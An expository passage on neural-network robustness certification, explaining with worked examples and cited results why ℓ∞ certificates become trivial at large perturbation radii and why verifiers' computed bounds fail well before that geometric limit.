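# Why robustness certificates become trivial for unlimited or very large ℓ∞ perturbations

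## What a robustness certificate claims

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set can alter a classifier's answer on a given input. Research on such proofs for neural networks grew out of the discovery that a change too faint for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Engineers have proposed many defences, but attackers who knew how a defence worked have often got past it. For the changes it covers, a proof holds against every method of attack, including those not yet invented.

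A certificate covers only a chosen set of changes to the input, usually defined by a limit on how much each pixel may change. With a limit of a few brightness steps out of 255, researchers can certify a good share of test images on suitably trained networks. With a very large limit, or none, the certificates carry no information. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) reported this for their own method and for leading methods of the time in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, and called it an open problem.

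### Margins, pixels and balls

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The margin m_{y,j}(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) is the score of the correct class y on the image x minus the score of a wrong class j. With ten classes, each image has nine margins, and the classifier is right when all nine are positive.

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Digital images usually have 256 levels, so one step is 1/255, and papers state perturbation limits as multiples of it: 8/255 is about 0.031, and 255/255 is the full range. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image, and its ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images x + δ where the norm of δ is at most ε. Despite its name, the ball is a box, because each pixel can take any value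 within ε of its original value, regardless of the other pixels.

A four-pixel image shows the effect of letting a perturbation change every pixel by up to ε. The top row is 0.9 and 0.1, the bottom row is 0.2 and 0.8, and a classifier must decide whether the bright pixels lie on the falling or the rising diagonal. It adds the two pixels on the falling diagonal and subtracts the other two, which gives a margin of 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4 in favour of "falling". The worst perturbation darkens both bright pixels by ε and brightens both dark ones by ε, so the margin can drop by at most 4ε. This bound certifies that no perturbation changes the answer for any ε below 0.35. At ε = 8/255, the smallest possible margin is still about 1.27. At ε = 0.4, the image can become 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, and the answer flips, although changing one pixel alone by 0.4 would have left the margin at 1.0. The changes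 add up across pixels, and an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels.

### Bounds from below and from above

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, frames the general task as a minimisation: finding, for each wrong class, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball. If all of these minima are positive, the image has a certificate. The diagonal classifier is linear, so its minimum takes one line of arithmetic to compute. For a network with nonlinear units, computing the exact minimum is NP-hard (the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the network). Verifiers, the programs that do this work, therefore often compute a lower bound on the minimum instead. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, the image has a certificate. If it is negative for any of them, there may be an adversarial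 example in the ball, or the bound may be too loose to tell. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network answers correctly under every allowed perturbation.

Testing comes at the same quantity from the other side. Researchers run an attack, for instance projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the pixels step by step in whatever direction makes the classifier's error worse, and count the images that survive. An attack that succeeds settles the matter for that image. An attack that fails proves nothing, since a better one might succeed tomorrow. So for any network and any ε:

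certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between the certified lower bound on robustness and the upper bound from attacks depends on the verifier as much as on the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi et al., 2026) reports results from two verifiers on one small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. A fast verifier based on linear constraints certified 42% of the images, while a much tighter one, which took about five and a half hours per image, certified 88%. PGD attacks succeeded on 10%. The true figure is therefore between 88% and 90%, so the fast verifier alone would have understated the network's robustness by more than half.

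The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be much wider than that, and a network can have a certified accuracy of zero even when no known attack does it much harm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two networks of the same architecture at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was trained to have good computed bounds, a practice known as certified training, and reached 65.08% certified accuracy and 68.39% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The other was trained only on adversarial examples and reached 72.41% under AutoAttack, but its certified accuracy was about zero. (The zero is rough, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds and the test stopped there.) *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified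 training, shows the same pattern on MNIST at ε = 0.1. An adversarially trained network reached 98.95% under attack with almost nothing certified, while a certifiably trained one reached 98.58% under attack and 98.52% certified.

Certified accuracy is also sensitive to the radius and to the random seed used in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. The mean certified share of 100 test images fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. At the middle radius, the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 percentage points, although the networks' ordinary accuracies were nearly identical. Small differences between published certified accuracies therefore probably deserve less weight than they get, at least where the spread between seeds is not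 reported, but this caution does not extend to a collapse to zero across many networks.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it also proves every true claim, given enough time. Soundness alone is cheap: a program that certifies nothing at all is perfectly sound. Completeness is where the cost lies, and in practice users set a time limit, after which even a complete verifier returns "unknown". (Some methods give a weaker guarantee, in which a false certificate can occur with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.)

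The field's annual competition reflects these priorities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property to prove (say, one image and one ε) and a timeout. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Wrong answers still occur, even from the winning program, α,β-CROWN. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182 and had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with 206 hidden counterexamples planted in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in several well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. A program may therefore give wrong answers even if the method it implements is sound. Such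 errors are a side issue for the puzzle about large perturbations, where the problem is too few certificates rather than false ones.

### One perturbation per image, or one for all

So far, the attacker could design a separate perturbation for each image. Zeng and colleagues study a weaker attacker, who must add the same perturbation, called a universal perturbation, to every image. This includes patterns that an attacker computes once from a trained network. It also includes backdoor triggers, where the attacker has tampered with the training data so that a chosen pattern makes the model give a chosen answer.

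Let r_i(δ) be 1 if all margins of image i stay positive when δ is added to it, and 0 otherwise. For n images the two worst cases are:

$$\text{sample-wise:}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} r_i(\delta_i)\qquad\qquad \text{universal:}\ \ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(\delta)$$

The sample-wise value takes the worst case for each image and then averages. The universal value averages first, and takes the worst case over the single perturbation that all images share. The second is never lower than the first, and the proof takes two lines:

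1. For any shared δ in the ball and any image i, r_i(δ) is at least the minimum of r_i over the ball, because δ is one of the candidates in that minimum.
2. Averaging over the images, every shared δ leaves an accuracy of at least the sample-wise value, and so the worst shared δ does too.

A sample-wise certificate is therefore also a valid universal certificate, though a pessimistic one. For example, suppose the four-pixel classifier is also given a second image, with 0.2 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.9 and 0.1 in the bottom row, whose correct answer is "rising" with a margin of 1.4. At ε = 0.4, an attacker who perturbs each image separately can cause both to be misclassified, so the sample-wise value is 0. But any shared perturbation that lowers the first image's margin raises the second's by the same amount, so it cannot cause both to be misclassified, and the universal value is 50%.

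Computing the universal value exactly is at least as hard as the single-image problem, which is the case n = 1. Researchers again aim for a lower bound, the universal certified accuracy, which Zeng and colleagues call the certified robust rate. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) describes the same goal as the provably correct worst-case accuracy under one bounded perturbation common to all inputs. It classes this as a relational problem, meaning that a verifier has to reason about several runs of the network together, because analyzing each run separately ignores that they share δ.

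### Two kinds of trivial result

A certified accuracy of zero is uninformative because accuracy can't be below zero, so the lower bound is true of every classifier. Zeng and colleagues got a certified accuracy of zero for their largest ordinarily trained MNIST network at a perturbation radius of only 8/255, with both the sample-wise method and their own.

A certified accuracy above zero can also be worthless. Take a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. No perturbation changes its answer, so on CIFAR-10, where one test image in ten is a cat, its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius, including 255/255 and above. This is clear without running a verifier. A network's certified accuracy must exceed that of such a constant classifier on the same images before it is evidence that the network can recognise things under perturbation. The 50% in the four-pixel example is not evidence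 of this, because with two images in two classes, a program that always answers "falling" also achieves 50%.

### The limitation that Zeng and colleagues report

Their paper makes this claim in Appendix D.2, as the first of two limitations. Some universal attacks have no ℓ∞ limit. They cite the adversarial patch that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, a region of the image that the attacker can fill with any pixel values. Most backdoor triggers have no such limit either. If the norm is unconstrained or very large, they write, "only trivial certification results can be obtained from our certification". They say that this limitation is common in the best sample-wise methods, and cite β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, and a verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, both from 2021. They add that any certification procedure needs some constraint on the perturbations, and leave the problem to future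 research.

Researchers certify robustness to much smaller perturbations than backdoor attackers use. For CIFAR-10, the 2026 competition's set of hard instances from certified training used radii of 2/255 and 8/255. The standard backdoor trigger in Zeng and colleagues' experiments had a norm of 255/255, about thirty times the larger radius. At that size, the certified figures for backdoored and clean models no longer differed.

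That short passage contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The claim that some constraint is necessary applies to all classifiers and all methods. It doesn't imply that the constraint must limit pixel magnitude, and it doesn't explain a result of zero at 8/255, or at any radius where the ball is still far from containing every possible image. The two sample-wise verifiers both split the problem into cases until they reach an exact answer, so with unlimited time they would return the true worst case. A trivial result from either one therefore means that the exact answer is itself trivial or that the verifier ran out of time.

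A certificate can fail because the network is not robust or because the method is too weak to prove that it is. The four-pixel classifier is an example of the first, since past ε = 0.35 the sample-wise worst case is zero on both images and a better verifier cannot change that. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 looks more like the second, with a certificate of about zero even though it keeps 72% of its answers under strong attack. Failing to certify a ball large enough to contain a patch or a trigger also does not show that a network is vulnerable to either. Such a ball contains an enormous number of images that no such attacker would produce, including, at the full range, clean pictures of something else, and it is not obvious that anyone should want the network to give the same answer for all of them.

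## Why no useful certificate covers every perturbation

An attacker with a large enough perturbation budget can turn a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat by giving every pixel the value it has in the cat picture. If a certificate for the dog photograph covers that change, the classifier must also label the cat picture "dog". A better verifier can't help, because no useful classifier has the property being certified.

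### An attacker with no limit

Let S(x) be the set of all images that an attacker can make from the image x. When the attacker may choose a separate perturbation for each image, the argument has four steps:

1. A certificate for an image x of class y means that the classifier answers y on every image in S(x).
2. If the attacker has no limit, S(x) is the whole space of images, whatever x is.
3. A single certificate therefore forces the classifier to answer y on every image there is.
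4. So a classifier that ever gives two different answers has no certificates, and its certified accuracy is exactly zero. A constant classifier, such as the one that always answers "cat", still scores the share of its class.

Nothing in these steps depends on how the classifier works or how anyone trained it. They hold for a perfect verifier too. In fact a complete verifier should have an easy time here, since any test image that gets a different answer is already a valid counterexample. For sample-wise attacks without a limit, then, the trivial result that Zeng and colleagues describe is the true worst case, and no information is lost in computing it. (A perturbation shared by all images needs a separate argument, because the attacker can't steer each image to a target of its own.)

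### Three thresholds

A finite limit can be just as bad as none, and it is possible to say exactly when.

At ε = 1, the ball around any image contains every valid image, because two pixel values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1. The four steps then apply unchanged. A smaller radius is enough for some images, such as 0.7 for an image whose pixels all lie between 0.3 and 0.7. An MNIST digit on a pure black background needs a radius of 1.

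At ε = 1/2, every ball contains the uniform mid-grey image, because every pixel value is within 1/2 of 0.5. Every image with a certificate must therefore get the same label as the grey image, so certified accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class. This limit is 11.35% on the MNIST test set, where 1,135 of the 10,000 digits are ones, and 10% on CIFAR-10. If pixels can only take the usual 256 levels, the exact middle isn't available and the threshold is 128/255. A classifier that isn't constant can still have certified accuracy above zero at this radius. For example, one that labels everything "cat" except a completely white picture has a certificate on every cat photograph with at least one pixel darker than the middle, but its certified accuracy can't exceed that of a classifier that always outputs "cat".

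Randomising the answers does not help either. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, analyse classifiers that choose each class with some probability. On the grey image these probabilities add up to 1, and an image's guaranteed chance of a correct answer cannot exceed the probability its class receives there. With ten equally common classes, the average guarantee is at most 10%.

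When ε is below 1/2, the distances between particular images matter. Let x and z be images of different classes, and let D be their ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference at any single pixel. Their midpoint (x + z)/2 is at distance D/2 from both. Once ε reaches D/2, the midpoint lies in both balls, and since the classifier can give it only one label, at most one of the two images can have a certificate. If ε is smaller than D/2, the balls don't overlap, because a shared image would put x and z less than D apart.

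The four-pixel linear classifier from the previous section is a small example of this. Its two images differ by 0.7 at every pixel, so D/2 is 0.35. Their midpoint has values 0.55 and 0.45 in both rows, which gives a margin of zero. So no classifier could certify both images at a larger radius than the linear one does.

With more than two images, checking pairs is still enough under an ℓ∞ limit. The allowed values at each pixel form an interval, and intervals that all overlap in pairs have a common point. So if every two balls in a group overlap, all of them share some image, and only one class in the group can have certificates. Three round balls, however, can overlap in pairs without sharing a point. Dai and colleagues show that in this case, with three equally likely inputs from three classes, a randomising classifier can guarantee an accuracy of 1/2. If all three balls share a point, the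 best guarantee is 1/3, which a constant classifier achieves.

### How far apart real images are

The D/2 threshold matters sooner for some datasets than for others. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They excluded a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images from two of the datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a selection of ImageNet classes). They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 images.

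| Dataset | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test to training image | Half the training distance | Usual test radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 94/255 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 | 0.005 |

On MNIST, any two training digits with different labels differ by at least 188 of the 255 brightness steps at some pixel. Half that distance is about 0.369 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, so even the radius of 0.3 that other papers use for MNIST is below it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the smallest distance between classes as the radius for testing robustness to random corruption, so the limit comes from the data rather than from a guess about what people can see.

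Crowding between the classes is very unlikely to explain the zero that Zeng and colleagues got on MNIST at 8/255, because that radius is only about a twelfth of the smallest radius at which two training digits conflict.

These measurements don't show how much robust accuracy is lost above the threshold. One conflicting pair means only that a classifier can't be robustly correct on both images, a loss of one in 50,000. The measurements also don't carry over to all kinds of data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports the same kind of measurement on thirteen datasets. Five contained examples with nearly identical features and different labels, mostly because the features had been reduced to binary values. In the worst case, removing enough examples to separate the classes left only 68% of them. Where two identical inputs have different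 labels, D is zero, and every classifier gets one of them wrong even without an attack.

### The lowest error any classifier could reach

Between the first conflict and ε = 1/2, the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to the share of the largest class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to compute this accuracy for two classes. The method connects two images of different classes whenever their perturbation sets overlap, then pairs off as many connected images as possible without using any image twice. Every pair contains at least one error. With 2,000 images in each class and 500 such pairs, at least 500 of the 4,000 images must be wrong, an error of at least 12.5%.

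Some classifier also achieves this figure. The Kőnig–Egerváry theorem on bipartite graphs guarantees that removing one well-chosen image per pair removes every conflict, so a classifier can then be right on all the remaining images.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the lowest possible error rises abruptly as the radius grows. Bhagoji and colleagues took the classes numbered 3 and 7 from standard image sets and found that this error was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where it rose to 50%. For digits, at least, this happens because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, and nearly every 3 has ink somewhere that a given 7 is blank. D is therefore close to 1 for nearly every pair, and D/2 is close to 0.5.

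Dohmatob's *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related bounds that depend only on the geometry of the class distributions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach from counting errors to other losses, such as cross-entropy, which is common in training.

For more than two classes, Dai and colleagues replace the pairing with a linear program that has one constraint for each group of differently labelled inputs whose perturbation sets share a point. They measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so their radii are on a different scale from those above. For three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), they found a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero, but an adversarially trained network's error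 did not fall much below 60%. They also cite the best certifiably robust models of the time, which had an error of 27% on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.52 and 60% on CIFAR-10 at 1.0, although the lowest possible error was zero in both cases.

Part of that gap is unavoidable in practice, because Dai and colleagues computed the bounds on the training images, so the bounds show what is possible for someone who already knows all the data. But the gap is still far too wide for the thresholds to explain, since networks in 2023 were failing at radii well below them.

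### Networks that reach the limit on known data

If ε is below half the smallest distance D between classes, no two balls with different labels overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier then exists. Their example assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A data point is at distance 0 from its own class and at least D from any other. A perturbation of size ε changes each of these distances by at most ε, so the correct class stays closest as long as ε is below D/2.

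A neural network can do the same and prove it cheaply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual weighted sum in each unit by

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b$$

which is the ℓ∞ distance between the input x and a stored list of numbers w, plus a constant b. If none of a unit's inputs changes by more than ε, its output doesn't change by more than ε either. This carries through any number of layers. Each class score can therefore move by at most ε and each margin by at most 2ε, so an image has a certificate whenever all its margins exceed 2ε. No verifier has to run. One ordinary pass through the network gives the answer.

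Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that two layers of these units are enough. Suppose a dataset has n points, and points of different classes are always more than 2r apart. The first layer has n units, each storing one data point as its w, so it computes the distance from the input to every data point. The second layer gives each class a score equal to minus the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class. On any data point, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, so all margins exceed 2r and the network has a certified accuracy of 100% on the dataset at radius r.

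So D/2 is the exact limit for a finite dataset, even for a small network with the simplest kind of certificate. But this network has memorised its data, and the theorem does not cover new images. A new image can lie closer to a training image of another class than to any from its own class, even when the training classes are far apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. A nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies such an image even without an attack.

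Robust learning may also require more examples. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that for some families of well-separated data, the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of features, while ordinary accuracy does not require this growth.

Results on test images are consistent with this. With a small conventional network on top, the version by Zhang, Cai and colleagues reached 93.09% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, so its certificates were far from trivial even at a radius that is very large by the field's standards. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 35.42%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that better training raised the plain version to 40.06%, a record at publication. The theorem guarantees 100% on the training images at 8/255 and even at three times that radius,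 which is still less than half the distance between the closest training images. Most of the shortfall therefore came from training and generalizing to new images, and little of it from geometry.

### Unbounded sets that allow useful certificates

The constraint that Zeng and colleagues call for doesn't have to limit the size of a change.

Suppose a bank's classifier uses income and debts to decide on loans and ignores the applicant's phone number. An attacker can replace the phone number with any other number without changing the decision. This perturbation set is unbounded, but the certified accuracy equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

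Ignoring a feature can even give the best accuracy under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues study two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ, and an attacker who can shift each feature by up to β. If a feature's means are within β of zero, the attacker can shift both classes to the same mean, so the feature no longer helps distinguish them. Suppose there are two independent features of variance 1, with means of ±1 and ±0.2, and β is 0.3. The best possible accuracy is about 85% without an attacker and about 76% with one, and the best classifier under attack uses only the first feature. The best accuracy would still be about 76% if the attacker could change the second feature without limit.

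Restricting the direction of change can also work. For example, a malware detector might score a program by counting its suspicious functions, so that adding code never lowers the score. Malware authors can add as much code as they like, but they can't remove the parts that do the damage. A flagged program therefore stays flagged however much code they add, which gives a certificate against an unbounded set of changes.

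This guarantee has to be one-sided. Adding functions can turn any program, harmless or not, into the one program that contains every function on the detector's list. If the certificate also had to cover additions to harmless programs, that program would have the same role as the grey image, and only one class could have certificates.

The exact condition is short. Given a list of inputs with known classes, some classifier can be right on the whole of S(x) for every x in the list if, and only if, no two inputs of different classes have overlapping sets. If two sets overlap, the classifier would have to give two answers on an input they share. If none do, it can answer y throughout S(x) for each x of class y, and anything elsewhere. Size plays no part in this. A limit of 1/2 on every pixel is bounded and fails, while the phone number is unbounded and works. Limits on the area or number of pixels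 that an attacker may change are another way to keep the sets apart. (The condition takes for granted that every image in S(x) should have the same answer as x, which is doubtful for large balls.)

The condition also applies only to the listed inputs. No useful classifier could have a certificate on every possible image, even at ε = 1/255, because a chain of one-step changes connects any dog picture to any cat picture. If every image in the chain had a certificate, the classifier would give them all the same label.

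### Letting the classifier abstain

Allowing a classifier to answer "don't know" might avoid some of these conflicts, depending on what the certificate guarantees. It doesn't help if the certificate still requires the correct class on the whole ball, because abstaining then counts as a wrong answer.

A weaker guarantee requires the classifier to be right on the clean image but lets it abstain elsewhere in the ball, as long as it never names a wrong class. The classifier can then abstain on the midpoint between two images and on the grey image. The certificates for x and z conflict only when ε reaches the full distance D, because x then lies in the ball around z. The classifier must name the class of x there, which would violate the certificate for z. Abstaining therefore doubles the threshold, from 27/255 to 54/255 for the CIFAR-10 training images and from 94/255 to 188/255 for MNIST. At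 ε = 1, every pair of images from different classes conflicts even with abstention, so only one class can have certificates.

The gain is also less useful than it looks. The classifier that satisfies the weaker guarantee right up to D recognises only exact copies of its stored images and abstains on everything else, so an attacker can make it abstain by changing one pixel by one step. Without the requirement to be right on clean images, a classifier that always abstains would be certified on every image at every radius. Anyone who reports such certificates should also report how often the classifier answers.

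### Checking an attack with an unlimited budget

The impossibility result gives researchers an easy way to check their experiments. For example, a proposed defence might keep 60% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. Researchers can then run the same attack with ε = 1. The true worst-case accuracy there is zero unless the classifier is constant, because the attacker could replace each image with any image that the classifier labels differently. If PGD still leaves 20% of the images correctly classified, it has missed changes that anyone could find by copying another test image. The 60% is then suspect too, because an attack that fails when it can choose any image has probably also missed adversarial examples within 8/255.

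*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this failure among the signs that a defence hides the gradients an attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends the same kind of check. With a budget of 1/2, replacing every test image with mid-grey requires no optimisation and reduces accuracy to the share of test images in one class. An attack with that budget should reduce accuracy at least as much. An attack that passes these checks may still be weak at 8/255, where adversarial examples are much harder to find.

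We can check verifiers in the same way. If a program certifies a correct answer at ε = 1 for a network that gives two different answers on valid images, the program has a bug. It also has a bug if it certifies two images of different classes at a smaller ε that is at least half the distance between them.

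## Why computed bounds fail long before the geometric limit

The largest MNIST network that Zeng and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had no certificates at 8/255, and geometry is very unlikely to be the reason. Part of the cause may be real weakness in the network, and part is how fast verifiers compute their bounds. These verifiers allow for combinations of values inside the network that no image can produce, and the resulting looseness in the bound grows with ε until it exceeds the margin.

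### Interval bound propagation

The simplest fast method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every activation in the network. A pixel with value x starts with the range [x − ε, x + ε], and IBP computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before.

Most of the networks in this field alternate between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants c. If the inputs have ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

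$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the table W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU unit then outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of the range. At the end of the network, the lower bound on a margin is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of the wrong one.

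On the four-pixel classifier, which has a single linear layer, applying the formula directly to the margin gives a midpoint of 1.4 and a half-width of 4ε. The lower bound, 1.4 − 4ε, is the exact worst case. IBP loses precision when the same quantity affects a later value through two paths. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simple example, the function x − x for x between 0 and 1. Its value is always 0, but IBP subtracts the ranges as if the two x's could differ, and returns the range from −1 to 1.

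Removing the minus signs has the same effect in a large network. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to 5 and all the units are on. Each layer then multiplies the half-width by 5, so a half-width of 8/255 per pixel grows to about 20 after four layers. The real outputs might move far less, because positive and negative weights partly cancel.

IBP's loss of precision depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Baader and colleagues compare two networks that both output 1 − x for x between 0 and 1. On that interval, IBP returns the exact output range, 0 to 1, for one network and a wider range, 0 to 1.5, for the other.

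### Linear relaxation

Terms can cancel if the verifier records how each value depends on the pixels, not only its range. Verifiers based on linear relaxation do this by bounding each value between two linear functions of the input. The best known is CROWN, which is mathematically identical to another verifier, DeepPoly, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The auto_LiRPA library applies the same procedure automatically to many kinds of network.

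Linear layers need no approximation. For a ReLU unit, let l and u be the lowest and highest values that its input z can take. If l is at least 0, the unit passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are exactly linear. If l is below zero and u above it, the unit is unstable, and the verifier replaces it by two straight lines:

$$\lambda z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

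The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Any slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and verifiers differ in how they set λ.

The bound on a margin then takes five steps:

1. Compute l and u for every ReLU unit, working forwards from the first layer.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace each of those outputs by its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and by its upper line if the weight is negative. The result can't be larger than the true margin.
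4. Express this sum in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only pixels remain.
5. Take the worst case over the ball.

After step 4 there is a linear function of the perturbation δ that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Let b be its value at the unperturbed image and a its list of coefficients, one per pixel. To minimise it, an attacker would lower every pixel with a positive coefficient by ε and raise every pixel with a negative one by ε. This gives

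$$m(x+\delta)\ \ge\ b + a\cdot\delta\ \ge\ b-\varepsilon\|a\|_1$$

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The image has a certificate if b − ε‖a‖₁ is positive for every wrong class.

### Two costs of a larger radius

The more visible loss comes from the subtracted term, ε‖a‖₁. This term adds up over all pixels, so even small coefficients can make it large. If the coefficients on an MNIST image average 0.01 in absolute value, ‖a‖₁ is 7.84, and a radius of 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.784. Sometimes the true minimum falls by the same amount. For the four-pixel classifier, the coefficients are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the formula again gives the true minimum.

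The result is trivial when ε has no limit because the bound in the formula then falls below zero however large b is, unless every coefficient is zero. A single zero coefficient, like the one for the phone number in the loan example, is not enough to prevent this. A verifier can clip the pixel ranges to [0, 1], which stops the bound from falling once ε reaches 1, but no classifier has useful certificates at that radius.

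The other cost is hidden in b. At the start, every unit is stable, because ε is tiny. As ε grows, more units become unstable and the verifier has to replace them by lines. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}$$

This gap is 3/4 for a range from −1 to 3 and r/2 for a range from −r to r. It can reduce the bound by up to its size times the unit's weight in the sum.

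In the first layer, the gap has a simple formula. Let z₀ be a unit's input on the unperturbed image, and s the sum of the absolute values of its weights from the pixels. The unit's input can range from z₀ − εs to z₀ + εs, so the unit becomes unstable when ε passes |z₀|/s. Above that, the gap is (ε²s² − z₀²)/(2εs). With z₀ = 0.5 and s = 20, the unit is stable up to ε = 0.025. The gap is about 0.11 at ε = 8/255 and 0.94 at ε = 0.1, so roughly tripling the radius makes the gap about eight times as large.

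The problem is worse in deeper layers, because their ranges l and u are also computed bounds. Gaps in early layers widen the ranges in later ones, which makes more units unstable and enlarges their gaps.

### A margin that never changes

A small example separates the network's behaviour from the looseness of the method. Let the margin be

$$m(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

where x ranges from −ε to ε and the two ReLUs are separate units in the network. The margin is always exactly 1, so the network is perfectly robust at every radius.

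IBP gives each unit the range from 0 to ε. The lowest value of the first unit minus the highest value of the second is −ε, so the bound is 1 − ε. The proof fails at ε = 1, where this bound reaches zero.

For linear relaxation, l = −ε and u = ε. The second unit has a negative weight, so the verifier uses its upper line, (x + ε)/2. The first unit has a positive weight and gets its lower line, λx. Together:

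$$m(x)\ \ge\ 1+\lambda x-\frac{x+\varepsilon}{2}\ =\ \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)+\Big(\lambda-\frac12\Big)x\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}-\varepsilon\,\Big|\lambda-\frac12\Big|$$

Here b = 1 − ε/2, which already includes the gap of r/2 with r = ε, and ‖a‖₁ = |λ − 1/2|. The best choice, λ = 1/2, removes the dependence on x and gives a bound of 1 − ε/2, so the proof fails at ε = 2. Baader, Müller and colleagues note that verifiers typically set λ to 0 or 1. In this example both choices give 1 − ε, which is no better than intervals.

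| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Radius where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 − ε | 1 |
| Linear relaxation, λ = 0 or 1 | 1 − ε | 1 |
| Linear relaxation, λ = 1/2 | 1 − ε/2 | 2 |
| Both units considered jointly | 1 | none |

With one such pair, the proofs fail only at radii of 1 and 2, which already cover the full pixel range of 0 to 1. But a network can have many pairs. With 100 of them, each on its own pixel, the true margin is still 1, while the bounds become 1 − 100ε and 1 − 50ε. The proofs then fail at 0.01 and 0.02, both below 8/255. So a network can have zero certified accuracy at a small radius even though no perturbation can fool it.

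Real networks rarely contain exact duplicate units, but many of their units respond to overlapping groups of pixels. A verifier that relaxes each unit separately loses part of the relation between these units in the same way.

### The convex relaxation barrier

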